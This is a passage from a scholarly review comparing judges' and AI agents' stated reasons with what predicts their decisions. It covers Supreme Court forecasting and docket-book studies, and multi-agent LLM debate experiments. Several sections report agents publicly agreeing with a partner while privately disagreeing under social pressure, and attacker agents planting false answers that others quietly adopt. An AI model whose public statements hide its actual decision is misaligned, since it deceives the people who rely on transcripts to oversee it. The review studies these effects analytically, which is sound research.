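Gerhardt (2003) observed in *Attitudes About Attitudes* that law professors generally believe the law constrains the Supreme Court, that most political scientists do not, and that the two groups had little to say to each other. Much of the evidence in this dispute came from cases already decided, where a researcher can adjust a theory until it fits. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) argued in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* that a theory of how courts behave should also predict future cases.

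*Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected predictions from a statistical model and from legal specialists before oral argument in every case the Court heard in its 2002 term. The model was trained on 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. It used six features of each case and no information about the legal arguments. The features were the court the case came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

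The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the experts 59.1%. They were almost equally accurate on individual votes, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. The model did better on outcomes because it was more accurate about the justices at the center of the Court, whose votes decided the close cases. Its lead over the experts is less impressive because the Court reverses about two thirds of the decisions it reviews, so someone who always guessed "reversed" would probably have beaten the experts too. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) describes a later model that correctly predicted 69.7% of outcomes and 70.9% of votes over about 60 years.

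Epstein, in *Introduction to the Symposium*, described the contest as one between two assumptions: that decisions depend largely on politics and the facts of the case, or that they reflect the law. It was not quite a fair test of the second assumption, because experts may fail to foresee a legal argument that later persuades five justices, and the model's six features may also contain legal information. For example, if an appeals court keeps adopting a reading of the law that the justices reject on legal grounds, knowing where a case came from will help to predict a reversal. The contest showed that a forecaster can do well without reading the legal arguments, but not that the arguments had no effect on the justices.

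### Ideology or legal philosophy

Ideology can predict votes even when justices decide on legal grounds. Justices who read the Constitution according to its original meaning often disagree with those who think its meaning develops over time, and newspapers tend to call the first group conservative and the second liberal. Gillman argued that judges acting in good faith may draw on ideology where the law leaves room for it. If so, an opinion that relies on original meaning could faithfully explain a vote that the justice's Segal–Cover score predicted years earlier.

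Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench?*, looked for a situation in which legal philosophy and politics would lead to different votes. If justices simply apply their legal philosophy, they should vote the same way whether or not their vote decides the case. In a five-to-four decision, only the majority's votes are decisive, because any one of those justices could have changed the result by switching sides. Clark and colleagues found that ideology predicts decisive votes better than other votes, even after they accounted for close cases being more divisive. The difference appeared mainly when the vote also determined whether the Court would set a precedent.

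Clark and colleagues concluded that justices weigh what they think the law requires in the present case against a wish to shape future law. If so, the majority opinion in a close case is especially likely to omit a real reason for the decision, and the dissent may be a more faithful account of its author's vote. Legal views still have a large role in their model, because a justice whose vote will not be decisive votes according to those views alone.

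### Cases in which the law made a difference

The US Supreme Court often takes a case because federal appeals courts, known as circuits, have interpreted the same law differently. *The Influence of Jurisprudential Considerations on Supreme Court Decisionmaking* (2006) examines 338 such cases from the 1985 to 1995 terms, with 2,988 votes. If justices care about legal soundness, they should tend to favor the interpretation that more circuits adopted, that drew fewer dissents and that more respected judges supported. The researchers measured respect by how often judges in other circuits cited a judge by name.

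All three factors had the expected effect. A justice was about six percentage points more likely to vote for a side that had three more circuits than its opponent than for one with equal numbers. When all three factors moved from typical to strongly favorable values, the probability rose by 16 points. These estimates control for ideology, measured by Martin–Quinn scores from the previous term. The researchers chose these scores because a measure built from votes gives ideology the best chance of explaining the results. If anything, liberal justices followed the larger side more than conservative ones did, which is the opposite of what the researchers would expect if the circuits and the justices simply shared a conservative outlook.

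The researchers chose cases where they thought legal influence would be easiest to find. Such cases made up about a third of the Court's work, and many concerned technical points of statute on which few justices would have strong political views. The attitudinal model may therefore be accurate for abortion cases but not for pension cases.

In *Does Legal Doctrine Matter?* (2008), Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman compared justices with presidents and members of Congress who had taken positions on the same cases. Politicians need not follow precedent, so their positions indicate how someone would decide on policy preferences alone. If a justice departs from politicians with similar views in the direction a legal doctrine supports, the doctrine is a likely cause. Bailey and Maltzman found such effects for precedent, deference to Congress and a strict reading of the right to free speech, although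 the effects varied from one justice to another. Politicians also have to please voters, so elections rather than law may explain some of the gap.

Another approach tests whether a new legal rule changes which facts affect justices' votes. Herbert Kritzer and Mark Richards compared votes on police searches before and after 1983, when the Court adopted a looser test of whether the police had good grounds for a search. A lower court's finding that the police had such grounds made the justices more likely to uphold the search after the change, but had no measurable effect before it. Segal and Spaeth objected that O'Connor's arrival in 1981 could have caused the shift, although Kritzer reported that it remained among justices who were on the Court in 1983 and 1984. Segal and Spaeth proposed a stricter test using justices who opposed a new rule. If the law influences these justices, the facts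 that the rule makes relevant should start to affect their votes only after the Court adopts it.

### How well an agent's initial answer predicts its last

An AI agent's initial answer serves the same purpose as the newspaper editorial, because it comes before any peer can influence the agent. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used initial answers to study groups of two or three agents debating 50 questions with no correct answer, taken from international opinion surveys. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 models and some combined models from three developers. At each turn, an agent replied to a peer's message and recorded how far it agreed with that message, which survey answer it now chose and why. Its peers saw only the reply.

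Qian also varied the tone of the debate. A friendly instruction told the agent to seek common ground, and a hostile one told it to test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. Other turns had no instruction about tone. The peers never saw these instructions. Qian then took five kinds of measurement from the same debates:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement the agent reports with its peer's message | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
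| Agreement that a separate judge model finds in the reply | Same level as the agent reported in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Change of answer between an agent's successive turns, in pairs | 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
| Change in the probability of an agent's current answer after a peer disagrees, for two open models | Up 3.0 points for Qwen3.8-27B, down 1.3 for Inkling |
| Initial answer compared with last answer | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

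An instruction that the transcript doesn't mention produced much of the disagreement in the hostile debates, and few agents changed their answers. Someone who read one of these debates would find many reservations and might conclude that the question had divided the group. In a further experiment, Qian privately told one agent to oppose its peer's main conclusion. The peer changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

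Reported agreement predicted a change of answer in one situation, when an agent strongly agreed with a peer that had disagreed with it. The agent changed its answer in all 35 such cases where both models came from the same family, and in 11 of the 20 where they came from different families. An explicit concession is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent has changed its answer, but it isn't evidence of which part of the peer's message caused the change.

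Agents also gave up reasons without changing their answers. Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl, but Terra challenged Inkling's claims that university suits everyone and is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections, rewrote its reasons and kept its answer. The answer evidently did not depend on those two claims by then, though they may have contributed to it at first.

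These results may not carry over to other debates. All the agents had the same information, and Qian suggests that arguments would matter more among agents that knew different things. Answers also seem less stable on factual questions. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o agents often changed disputed answers without hearing from a peer.

### The model's own opinion and the facts that disappear

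Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, predicted debate outcomes from the answer the underlying model gives when asked directly, outside the debate. Their agents debated yes-or-no questions about 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. Each agent started with some of the facts and an assigned position. After three rounds, the group's majority matched the model's direct answer in 58.7% to 75.6% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could read one another.

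Wan and colleagues concluded that the debates remain anchored in the model's prior opinion. The higher figures support this, but 58.7% is weak evidence because a coin toss would match a yes-or-no answer half the time. A match could also mean the same facts influenced both the group and the lone model, in which case the agents' stated reasons could be accurate.

They also measured how many facts survived the debate. Let *F* be the set of facts that the agents hold between them at the start, and *F*ⱼ the set that appears in any agent's output after round *j*. Retention is

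*R*ⱼ = |*F* ∩ *F*ⱼ| / |*F* ∪ *F*ⱼ|

Retention is the share of the agents' starting facts that still appear in at least one agent's output. For critical facts, meaning those whose omission could change the judgment, retention fell by 21.7% to 72.4% over three rounds. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts in news stories even when they wrote for three rounds without interacting, and 67.8% when they all read one another's output.

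Wan and colleagues applied the same formula to each agent separately and found losses of 60.5% to 84.8%. This version can exaggerate forgetting. An agent that keeps its own four facts and adds four from its peers scores 4/8, or 0.5, although it has lost nothing. The whole-group figures are a better measure of what disappeared.

A fact that influenced an agent in the first round may therefore be missing from the last. A summarizing agent that reads only the final messages could not report that fact, even if the debate was honest. But the measure tracks only what agents write, so it cannot show whether a missing fact influenced the outcome.

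### A hidden anchor for each agent

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, inferred a predictor from the course of the debate itself. Three agents tried to identify a disease from a list of symptoms. Each gave probabilities for its leading candidates with a short explanation, read one peer's response and revised its own, for five rounds. Let *x*ᵢ(*k*) be agent *i*'s probabilities after round *k*. Pokharel and Dantu proposed that

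*x*ᵢ(*k* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*k*) − α Σⱼ [*x*ᵢ(*k*) − *x*ⱼ(*k*)] − βᵢ [*x*ᵢ(*k*) − *b*ᵢ]

The sum covers the peers that agent *i* reads, and α is how strongly they influence it. The *anchor* *b*ᵢ is a fixed set of probabilities that the agent never states, and βᵢ is how strongly the anchor pulls the agent back.

Two older models of human opinion are special cases. If βᵢ = 0, the agent only moves toward its peers, as in the DeGroot model. If *b*ᵢ equals the agent's initial probabilities, the result is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people partly stick to their first opinion. In both models, if the adjustments are small enough, every agent's probability for a disease stays within the range of the group's initial probabilities.

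With a separate anchor, an agent's probability can rise above every agent's initial value. Suppose an agent gives a disease a probability of 0.6, its peer gives 0.5 and the agent's anchor is 0.9, with α = 0.2 and βᵢ = 0.3. The peer lowers the agent's probability by 0.02 and the anchor raises it by 0.09, so the new value is 0.67. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial figure.

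A model with more adjustable quantities almost always fits old data better, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two runs of each case and predicted a third. The table shows *R*², the share of the variation in round-to-round changes that each model predicted. A negative value means the model predicted worse than always guessing the average change.

| Agents' model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
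|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Only Llama clearly needed a separate anchor, but the evidence for this comes from ten cases. The anchor's estimated strength was also statistically compatible with zero for 46% of the agents in individual runs. Pokharel and Dantu caution that they inferred the anchor from the agents' answers and did not find it inside the model.

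The equation also doesn't include the agents' explanations. If two agents each found the other's explanation convincing, both could become more confident than either was at the start, and this would appear in the fitted equation as an effect of their anchors. The same would happen if agents simply became more confident each time they answered. The experiment had no control condition without peers to separate these possibilities, so a good fit for the anchor model is not evidence that the explanations were irrelevant.

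### Predictable answers can still have real reasons

In the party-venue example, agent A answers 10 at the start and at the end, so its initial answer predicts its final one. That would be true whether its point about the cost of food produced the answer or was a rationalization.

Qian's finding that more than nine in ten answers stay the same is therefore evidence against the claim that the agents reached their answers by persuading one another. It doesn't show whether each agent accurately reported why it initially held its answer. Segal–Cover scores have the same limitation for justices. A conservative outlook might lead a justice to accept a legal argument that then determines the vote, or it might determine the vote directly, with the justice finding an argument later. The score would predict the vote equally well in both cases.

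Even rare changes of mind can alter a group's answer. Suppose three agents split two to one between two answers, and each has an independent 5% chance of switching during the debate. The majority answer will then change in about 9% of debates. A message that persuaded one agent may explain the outcome of those debates, even though initial answers correctly predict 95% of individual final answers.

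### Text that already contains the result

The opposite mistake is to trust stated reasons too much because they predict the outcome well. In *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues (2016) trained a program on 584 of that court's judgments. With the verdict removed from the text, the program predicted with an average accuracy of 79% whether the court had found a human rights violation. The section on the facts was especially informative, which might suggest that the facts largely determined the decisions.

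But the court publishes its account of the facts in the same document as its ruling, so whoever finalizes that account can know the result and may give more space to the facts that support it. Aletras and colleagues used the judgments in place of the original applications, which they did not have. In *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions* (2023), Masha Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols argued that such work classifies finished judgments rather than forecasting decisions. A forecast may use only information that exists before the court decides, as the Segal–Cover scores and the 2002 contest did.

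An earlier study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), *Using Machine Learning to Predict Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, shows how little we can learn about reasons from accuracy. Their program averaged 75% accuracy when given the text of the judgments and 65% when given only the judges' surnames. When they trained it on older cases and tested it on later ones, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. This drop suggests that some of the learned patterns did not last, which is a separate problem from leakage because the later texts were also finished judgments.

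A summarizing agent's report has the same defect as a published judgment if the agent writes it after the group has decided. A program could probably recover the outcome from almost any such report, whether or not the reasons in it had influenced anyone. A transcript precedes the group's outcome, but agents write most of its messages after they have given an answer. Qian found that the average probability of Qwen3.8-27B's chosen answer jumped from 45.9% to 93.0% once its own earlier answer was in the text it was reading, and attributed the jump to the model having stated an answer at all. Anyone who uses an agent's messages to predict its final answer should therefore compare the result with a prediction from its initial answer alone. If the messages don't improve the prediction, their accuracy may come entirely from repeating the initial answer.

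## Comparing the public record with private votes and answers

A justice who loses the argument in conference can still sign the majority opinion, and the public then sees a unanimous Court. *Unanimity and Disagreement on the Supreme Court* (Sunstein, 2014) distinguishes an *actual consensus*, in which the justices agree, from a *norm of consensus*, under which they disagree but keep it from the public. The published decisions look the same in both cases, so scholars need a second record from a private setting to tell them apart. The justices' own notes provide such a record for courts, and researchers can create one for AI agents by questioning each agent in private.

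### Docket books and published unanimity

Some Supreme Court justices recorded their colleagues' conference votes in *docket books*, which *Introduction* (Urofsky, 2015) describes as little notebooks with small locks. Scholars can compare these votes with the ones the Court later announced. If the justices voted seven to two in conference and the announced vote was nine to none, two of them changed sides in between, and the opinion probably won't mention it.

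The comparison matters most for the Court's early history. According to Sunstein, only 8.4% of decisions from 1801 through 1940 had a dissent, and 1.7% had a concurring opinion. Both became routine after 1941, and since then about 17% of decisions a year have been decided by a single vote. Sunstein attributes much of the change to Harlan Fiske Stone, who became Chief Justice in 1941 and did not mind split decisions. Sunstein thinks the norm of consensus collapsed while actual disagreement rose much less. If so, an outsider who compared opinions from before and after 1941 would have overestimated the rise in disagreement, because the justices had also become more willing to publish it.

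Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001), in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, pointed out that scholars had relied on this account for four decades without systematic evidence that the norm had ever existed. They tested for it using the docket books of Morrison Waite, Chief Justice from 1874 to 1888. If a norm of consensus kept disagreement out of the published decisions, some cases that divided the justices in conference should have ended in unanimous decisions, and the docket books supported that prediction.

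This was a real test, because the justices could have been as united in conference as they were in public. But a justice who voted no in conference and later signed the opinion may have found it convincing. Comparing votes from two different dates can't distinguish that justice from one who still disagreed but kept quiet.

### Why justices changed their votes

Private records also survive from the Court under Chief Justice Taft in the 1920s, and Cushman's *Inside the Taft Court* uses them to study 117 of its major cases. By far the most common change of position was for a justice who had dissented or passed in conference to join the eventual majority. James McReynolds, who was famous for his bad temper, did this most often. New justices were no more likely to change position than senior ones, which is some evidence that inexperience doesn't explain the changes.

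The published votes were also a misleading guide to individual justices' attitudes. Taft, McReynolds and Oliver Wendell Holmes appear more favorable to civil rights and civil liberties in the Court's opinions than they were in conference. In *Whitney v. California*, a free speech case, Louis Brandeis was at first inclined to dissent but filed what became a landmark concurrence. His vote therefore matched those of justices whose view of free speech he didn't share.

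In another case, the private notes support a legal explanation. In 1923 the Court had struck down a minimum wage law for women in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*. By 1925, Cushman reports, five justices thought that decision was wrong, which was enough to overturn it. It survived because four of the five continued to follow it as precedent. Segal and Spaeth found that dissenters rarely give way to precedents they opposed, so these votes may be exceptional. But an opinion that cited precedent would have faithfully explained how these four justices voted.

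In *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996) studied why justices switched votes in a later period, from 1969 to 1985. They tested whether switches were explained by the justice's policy goals, uncertainty about the issues, the Chief Justice's interest in protecting the powers of that office, or other institutional pressures. Policy strategy explained most of the switches, while uncertainty and institutional pressure explained only a few. Maltzman and Wahlbeck concluded that a final vote depends on the politics of opinion writing as well as on the justice's initial preferences. The published opinion may therefore contain a rule that its author narrowed to win a vote, without disclosing the bargain that led to it.

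Whether such an omission makes the opinion unfaithful depends on what the opinion is supposed to explain. A justice who joins an existing majority, like agent C in the party-venue example, doesn't change the result, so the opinion would be misleading only about how many justices found its reasons persuasive. But if the bargain held together a majority of five, the opinion would leave out part of what caused the result.

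A unanimous vote doesn't necessarily hide strong disagreement. In *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012) found that about 30% of the Court's argued decisions between 1946 and 2009 were unanimous. They argue that when little is at stake ideologically, even a slight reluctance to dissent will produce a unanimous vote. In their data, a dissent in the lower court, which suggests higher stakes, reduced the probability of unanimity by about seven percentage points. A conflict between appeals courts, which often concerns a technical point, raised it by about six.

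### How reliable the notes are

Docket books are more reliable for votes than for reasons, because a vote is just a mark beside a name, while the record of a remark depends on one listener's attention, shorthand and handwriting. The only docket books that survive from the Taft Court are Pierce Butler's, for the 1922 to 1924 terms, and Stone's, for the 1924 to 1929 terms. Cushman found Butler's notes detailed and readable, but Stone's handwriting was so difficult that it was often unclear what his notes said. The two justices' books overlap only for the 1924 term, so for the other terms there is no second record from the period to check them against.

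Even an accurately recorded conference vote may not reflect what the justice privately thought, because eight colleagues heard it. A justice who switched could have voted strategically in conference and sincerely in public, in which case the public vote would be the one that showed the justice's real view. Cushman's sample also consists of decisions that scholars regard as major, and the pressure to present a united Court may have been different in routine cases.

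The largest limitation is that the conference vote came before the opinion was written, and no one took another confidential vote after the drafts circulated. In an experiment with AI agents, researchers can repeat the private question at any stage.

### Public agreement under social pressure

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model discuss for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles inclined them toward opposite sides. At each turn, an agent wrote a public message and an *off-the-record* response, which its instructions described as confidential, and the other agent saw only the public message. Both the message and the response began with the agent's decision.

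In some runs, the researchers added background that made open disagreement costly for one of the agents, such as a past favor from the other agent or a future benefit that depended on it. No instruction told either agent to agree. The results below are for the agent under pressure, averaged over ten models:

| Background | Turns in which the public and off-the-record decisions differed |
|---|---|
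| None added | 2.8% |
| Gave the agent more reason to hold its position | 0.5% |
| Made open disagreement costly | 39.9% |

When one agent had something to lose by disagreeing, its partner's public and private decisions differed in only 0.6% of turns. The agent's own decisions differed more often, with rates ranging from 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-5.4 agents expected to depend on their partner later, they sided with it publicly in every turn but privately in only a third.

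Some agents identified the pressure when they answered off the record. In the promotion scenario, one agent said it had sided with the committee partly to honor its sponsor's influence, and that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient. Someone who read only the transcript would see that the agent agreed, but not this explanation.

The low rates without pressure show that calling a response confidential doesn't by itself make an agent contradict its public position. But an agent under pressure may still express doubt because it was trained on fiction and memoirs, where people who depend on a powerful colleague usually confess doubts in confidential notes. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore treat the off-the-record response as a second output for comparison, not as the agent's real belief. Their experiment does establish that the audience affected the agent's stated decision,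 because the two responses followed the same public history and their instructions differed mainly in who would see the answer.

### Hints of a consensus that did not exist

People sometimes go along with a view because they wrongly think everyone else holds it. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. They wrote 480 workplace decisions in which the agents can proceed, block or send the case for review, and only one choice is correct. In one, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer that passes through several new, anonymous digital wallets. The paperwork is complete but the explanation is vague, so the correct choice is to send the case for review.

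Four agents first decided each case alone. They then read comments that supposedly came from peers. The researchers had written these comments to hint at a particular wrong choice, such as approving a transfer, without reporting any votes. Each agent then gave a public decision and guessed what the group had privately decided.

All nine models did worse after reading the comments. Accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and by 47.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 9.8% to 47.3% of cases, depending on the model, at least three of the four agents were right on their own but at most one was right afterward.

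Gemini-2.5-Pro's choices varied with the content of the comments. It chose the hinted answer in 19.4% of its decisions after ambiguous comments, 15.1% after explicit recommendations and 6.5% after neutral comments. Qwen-2.5-7B chose it at almost the same rate after ambiguous comments (59.4%) as after explicit recommendations (61.0%).

It is less clear that mistaken beliefs about the group caused the errors. Agents guessed their peers' private majority wrongly in 55.6% to 77.1% of cases, but Qwen-2.5-7B, which had the lowest rate of wrong guesses, had by far the highest rate of abandoning a correct answer for the hinted one. Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest rate of wrong guesses but abandoned correct answers relatively rarely. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their averages cannot show whether wrong guesses and wrong decisions occurred together, or whether one caused the other.

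The researchers then showed each agent what the others had decided alone. Of the agents that had given up a correct answer, between 62.3% and 100% returned to it, depending on the model. This could mean that they had only been deferring to an imagined majority, or that they were now following a more accurate one, since the disclosure also gave each agent three more answers, most of them usually correct.

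*Phantom Consensus* therefore has the same weakness as the docket books. The agents gave their private decisions before they saw the comments, and nobody asked them again in private afterward. An agent convinced by the comments and one that merely went along with them would produce identical data.

### Private change that the transcript does not show

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the agents were attackers instructed to keep asserting the same false answer. The other agents received no warning. After each round, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask each ordinary agent for its answer, which its peers never saw. A judge model labeled these private answers and also labeled each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring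 the false claim.

Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer in private. This rose to 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. With three attackers, ordinary agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7% of them.

| Public message | Share of turns in which the agent's private answer was false |
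|---|---|
| Ignored the false claim | 36.6% |
| Endorsed it | 34.3% |
| Hedged | 21.2% |
| Rejected it | 7.4% |
| Unrelated | 0.5% |

In one discussion, the attackers insisted that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, when the correct answer is Amsterdam. An agent called Grace privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round. In the chat between those answers, Grace remarked on how many participants had mentioned Amsterdam and asked what might explain the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript would probably have thought Grace was undecided.

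Part of the gap comes from the format, because participants in an open chat don't have to state an answer. Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, far more often than agents with the false answer endorsed it. This check is reasonable but not decisive, because an agent that disagrees with a claim has something new to add, while one that accepts it may see no need to repeat what the attackers have just written.

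Agents that knew the truth also didn't reliably defend it. In the remaining turns, they stayed silent, hedged or went along with the false claim. Knowing more facts didn't protect a model either. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85% correctly before the discussion. With three attackers, HY3 agents ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts they had known, and GPT-OSS-120B agents on 80%.

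Huang and colleagues did not have the group vote, but their figures suggest that with three attackers, the false answer would get about seven of the ten votes on average. Three would come from the attackers and a little more than four from the seven ordinary agents (60.5% of them). The transcript would include the messages that caused this result, because the attackers posted them openly, but it would contain far less evidence that the messages had worked.

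### Two opposite gaps

The transcript overstated how far an agent had moved toward its partner in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' experiment, but understated how far agents had moved toward the attackers in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so no single correction can be used to infer agents' private answers from their public messages.

| Evidence | When the private answer was given | How it differed from the public record | Conditions |
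|---|---|---|---|
| Docket books | Before the opinion | More disagreement in private | Long-term colleagues and, before 1941, a norm of consensus |
| *Phantom Consensus* | Before the peer comments | More correct decisions in private | Scripted hints about what the group thought |
| *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* | At the same turn as the public message | More disagreement in private | Costly disagreement; every message stated a decision |
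| *Believed but Not Said* | After every round | More acceptance of a false claim in private | Repeated factual claim; agents could avoid giving an answer |

Huang and colleagues relate their result to research on people. Pressure from a majority mostly makes people agree in public while keeping their own view, whereas a persistent minority tends to change private judgments more than public behavior. The comparison fits the experiment with three attackers among ten agents, because the attackers were a minority. It doesn't explain the other experiment, in which pressure from a single partner mainly affected public statements.

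Three other differences seem at least as important. First, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave their agents a reason to avoid open disagreement, and Huang and colleagues did not. Second, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues asked for judgments, such as whether someone deserved a promotion, and each agent's role gave it a position to return to in private. Huang and colleagues asked about obscure facts, on which an agent that doubts its memory has little to rely on except what others say. Third, the agents in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' experiment had to open every message with a decision, so they could not respond with silence, and the gap that Huang and colleagues found could hardly have appeared.

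An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. For example, researchers could require Huang and colleagues' agents to state an answer in every message. If the gap disappeared, the transcript's main fault was that it was incomplete, which a developer can easily fix. If the agents still wrote the true answer in public and the false one in private, the problem would be more serious.

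### The same answer for different reasons

A group's private and public answers can agree even when its members have different reasons for them. Courts reveal some of these differences through concurring opinions, which often signal disagreement with the majority's reasoning. Epstein, Landes and Posner found at least one concurring opinion in 41% of unanimous Supreme Court decisions. A majority vote among agents doesn't reveal such disagreement, because it counts only their answers.

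Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, measured how similar the reasoning was among agents that had chosen the same answer. As an illustration, they describe three agents that all correctly recommend atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how the drug works. At most one account can be right, but the unanimous vote does not show this.

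Their measure divides each agent's reasoning into steps. For agents *i* and *j* it is

*A*(*i*, *j*) = ½ [ the average best match in *j* for each step of *i* + the average best match in *i* for each step of *j* ]

The match between two steps is their similarity in meaning, as a language model estimates it, or −1 if a second model detects a contradiction. Wang and Yang also reported the similarity and the contradictions separately. They had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer medical questions independently and then debate them for one round. They compared ordinary debate with a version that required each agent to make a specific claim, name the medical fact behind it and agree or disagree with a peer's claim. On 499 questions that had between three and ten answer options, the results were:

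| Debate format | Stage | Similarity | Contradictory steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before debate | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| Ordinary | After debate | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| Claims with named facts | Before debate | 0.836 | 13.7% |
| Claims with named facts | After debate | 0.914 | 12.7% |

After ordinary debate, agents with the same answer contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was also less alike. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. A reader who checks a transcript only for contradictions would wrongly conclude that the debate had made the agents' reasoning more alike.

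The two halves of this result are not equally well supported. The loss of similarity was modest for Qwen and larger in a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, but on four-option questions the overall measure was almost the same for agents that debated and agents that only voted. The fall in contradictions depends on which questions Wang and Yang counted, because they had to leave out every question on which no two agents agreed. After ordinary debate, that excluded about 14% of the questions, probably including many of the hardest. When they assumed the worst case for the missing questions, debating agents contradicted each other more often than agents that had only voted.

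Similar reasoning is also not necessarily faithful, because agents with a shared bias can all give the same rationalization. Agents can also truthfully report different reasons for the same choice. On a set of four-option questions, 23 of the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning involved different lines of reasoning that did not conflict. An accurate summary of those cases would report both lines, and a summarizing agent that merged them would wrongly imply that the agents shared the same reasoning.

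### Testing the private answer

Like a public message, a private answer is text that a model generates in response to a prompt, so it deserves more trust only if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. Huang and colleagues checked this more thoroughly than the other researchers did.

Timing evidently does not explain the gap between agents' public messages and their private answers. The researchers asked for the private answer after the round, so an agent could have posted its message while it still held the true answer and then changed its mind when a later speaker replied. They therefore looked separately at the last speaker in each round, because no message came between its post and its private answer. When those agents held the false answer, they hedged on or ignored the claim in 54.0% of turns, compared with 57.8% for all agents.

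**Wording** mattered more. The original prompt told agents to rely on their knowledge and on what the group had discussed, so a false answer might have been a report of the discussion. Because no private answer ever entered the chat, the researchers could reconstruct the same moment from their logs and ask a different question. The following figures come from a sample of discussions with three attackers:

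| Question to the agent | False answers at the end |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 58.8% |
| What do you yourself believe is correct? | 53.1% |
| Which answer did the group reach? | 61.5% |

Most false answers persisted when Huang and colleagues changed the wording to ask for the agent's own view, so agents were doing more than summarizing the chat. The rate of false answers fell from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma but hardly changed for Mistral. When an agent thought the group had settled on the false answer, its own answer was true in 13.7% of cases. A researcher who used only the original wording would have overestimated private change more for some models than for others.

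The labels add a smaller error. A second judge model agreed with the original on 87.5% of private answers, and correcting for their differences lowered the final rate with three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%. Public messages are harder to classify, and Huang and colleagues note that the judge may have missed implicit endorsements, which would make the gap between private answers and public messages look wider than it was.

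Even a stable private answer shows only what an agent would answer, not why. Qian's agents recorded their reasons where peers couldn't see them, but a privately stated reason needs the same causal test as a public one. Instead of asking agents for their reasons, some researchers try to read an agent's premises from the model's internal activations.

Repeated private answers show when an agent changed its mind, which narrows the search for a cause. Huang and colleagues found that an agent without the false answer adopted it in 9% of rounds when no other ordinary agent held it, and in 66% when five or more did. They concluded that ordinary agents pass the false answer on to one another. But the same pattern could appear if agents listened only to the attackers, because more of them would adopt the more plausible false claims. The agents that already held the false answer also endorsed it in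 only about a third of their messages, so much of any influence they had would have had to come from hedges and questions like Grace's. Researchers would have to rerun the discussion without those messages to find out whether it did.

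## Experiments that vary a hidden factor and check whether the reasons mention it

A direct way to test stated reasons is to randomly vary one feature of a case, such as the defendant's nationality, and compare the decisions in the two versions. This feature is called the *planted factor*. Because the versions are assigned by chance, a difference in decisions too large to be luck must come from this factor. The experimenter then checks whether the written reasons include it. Unlike docket books and private answers, which can show that someone's position changed, a planted factor can show what changed it.

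### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) later reused the case and described it in detail. The defendant was a general who had supplied soldiers and weapons to an army that he knew was committing crimes, and that carried out massacres in the Bosnian War. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. The only question on appeal was whether that offense requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes or any substantial help is enough. The researchers wanted a case under unfamiliar law so that judges would not notice changes to the materials or rely on what they already knew.

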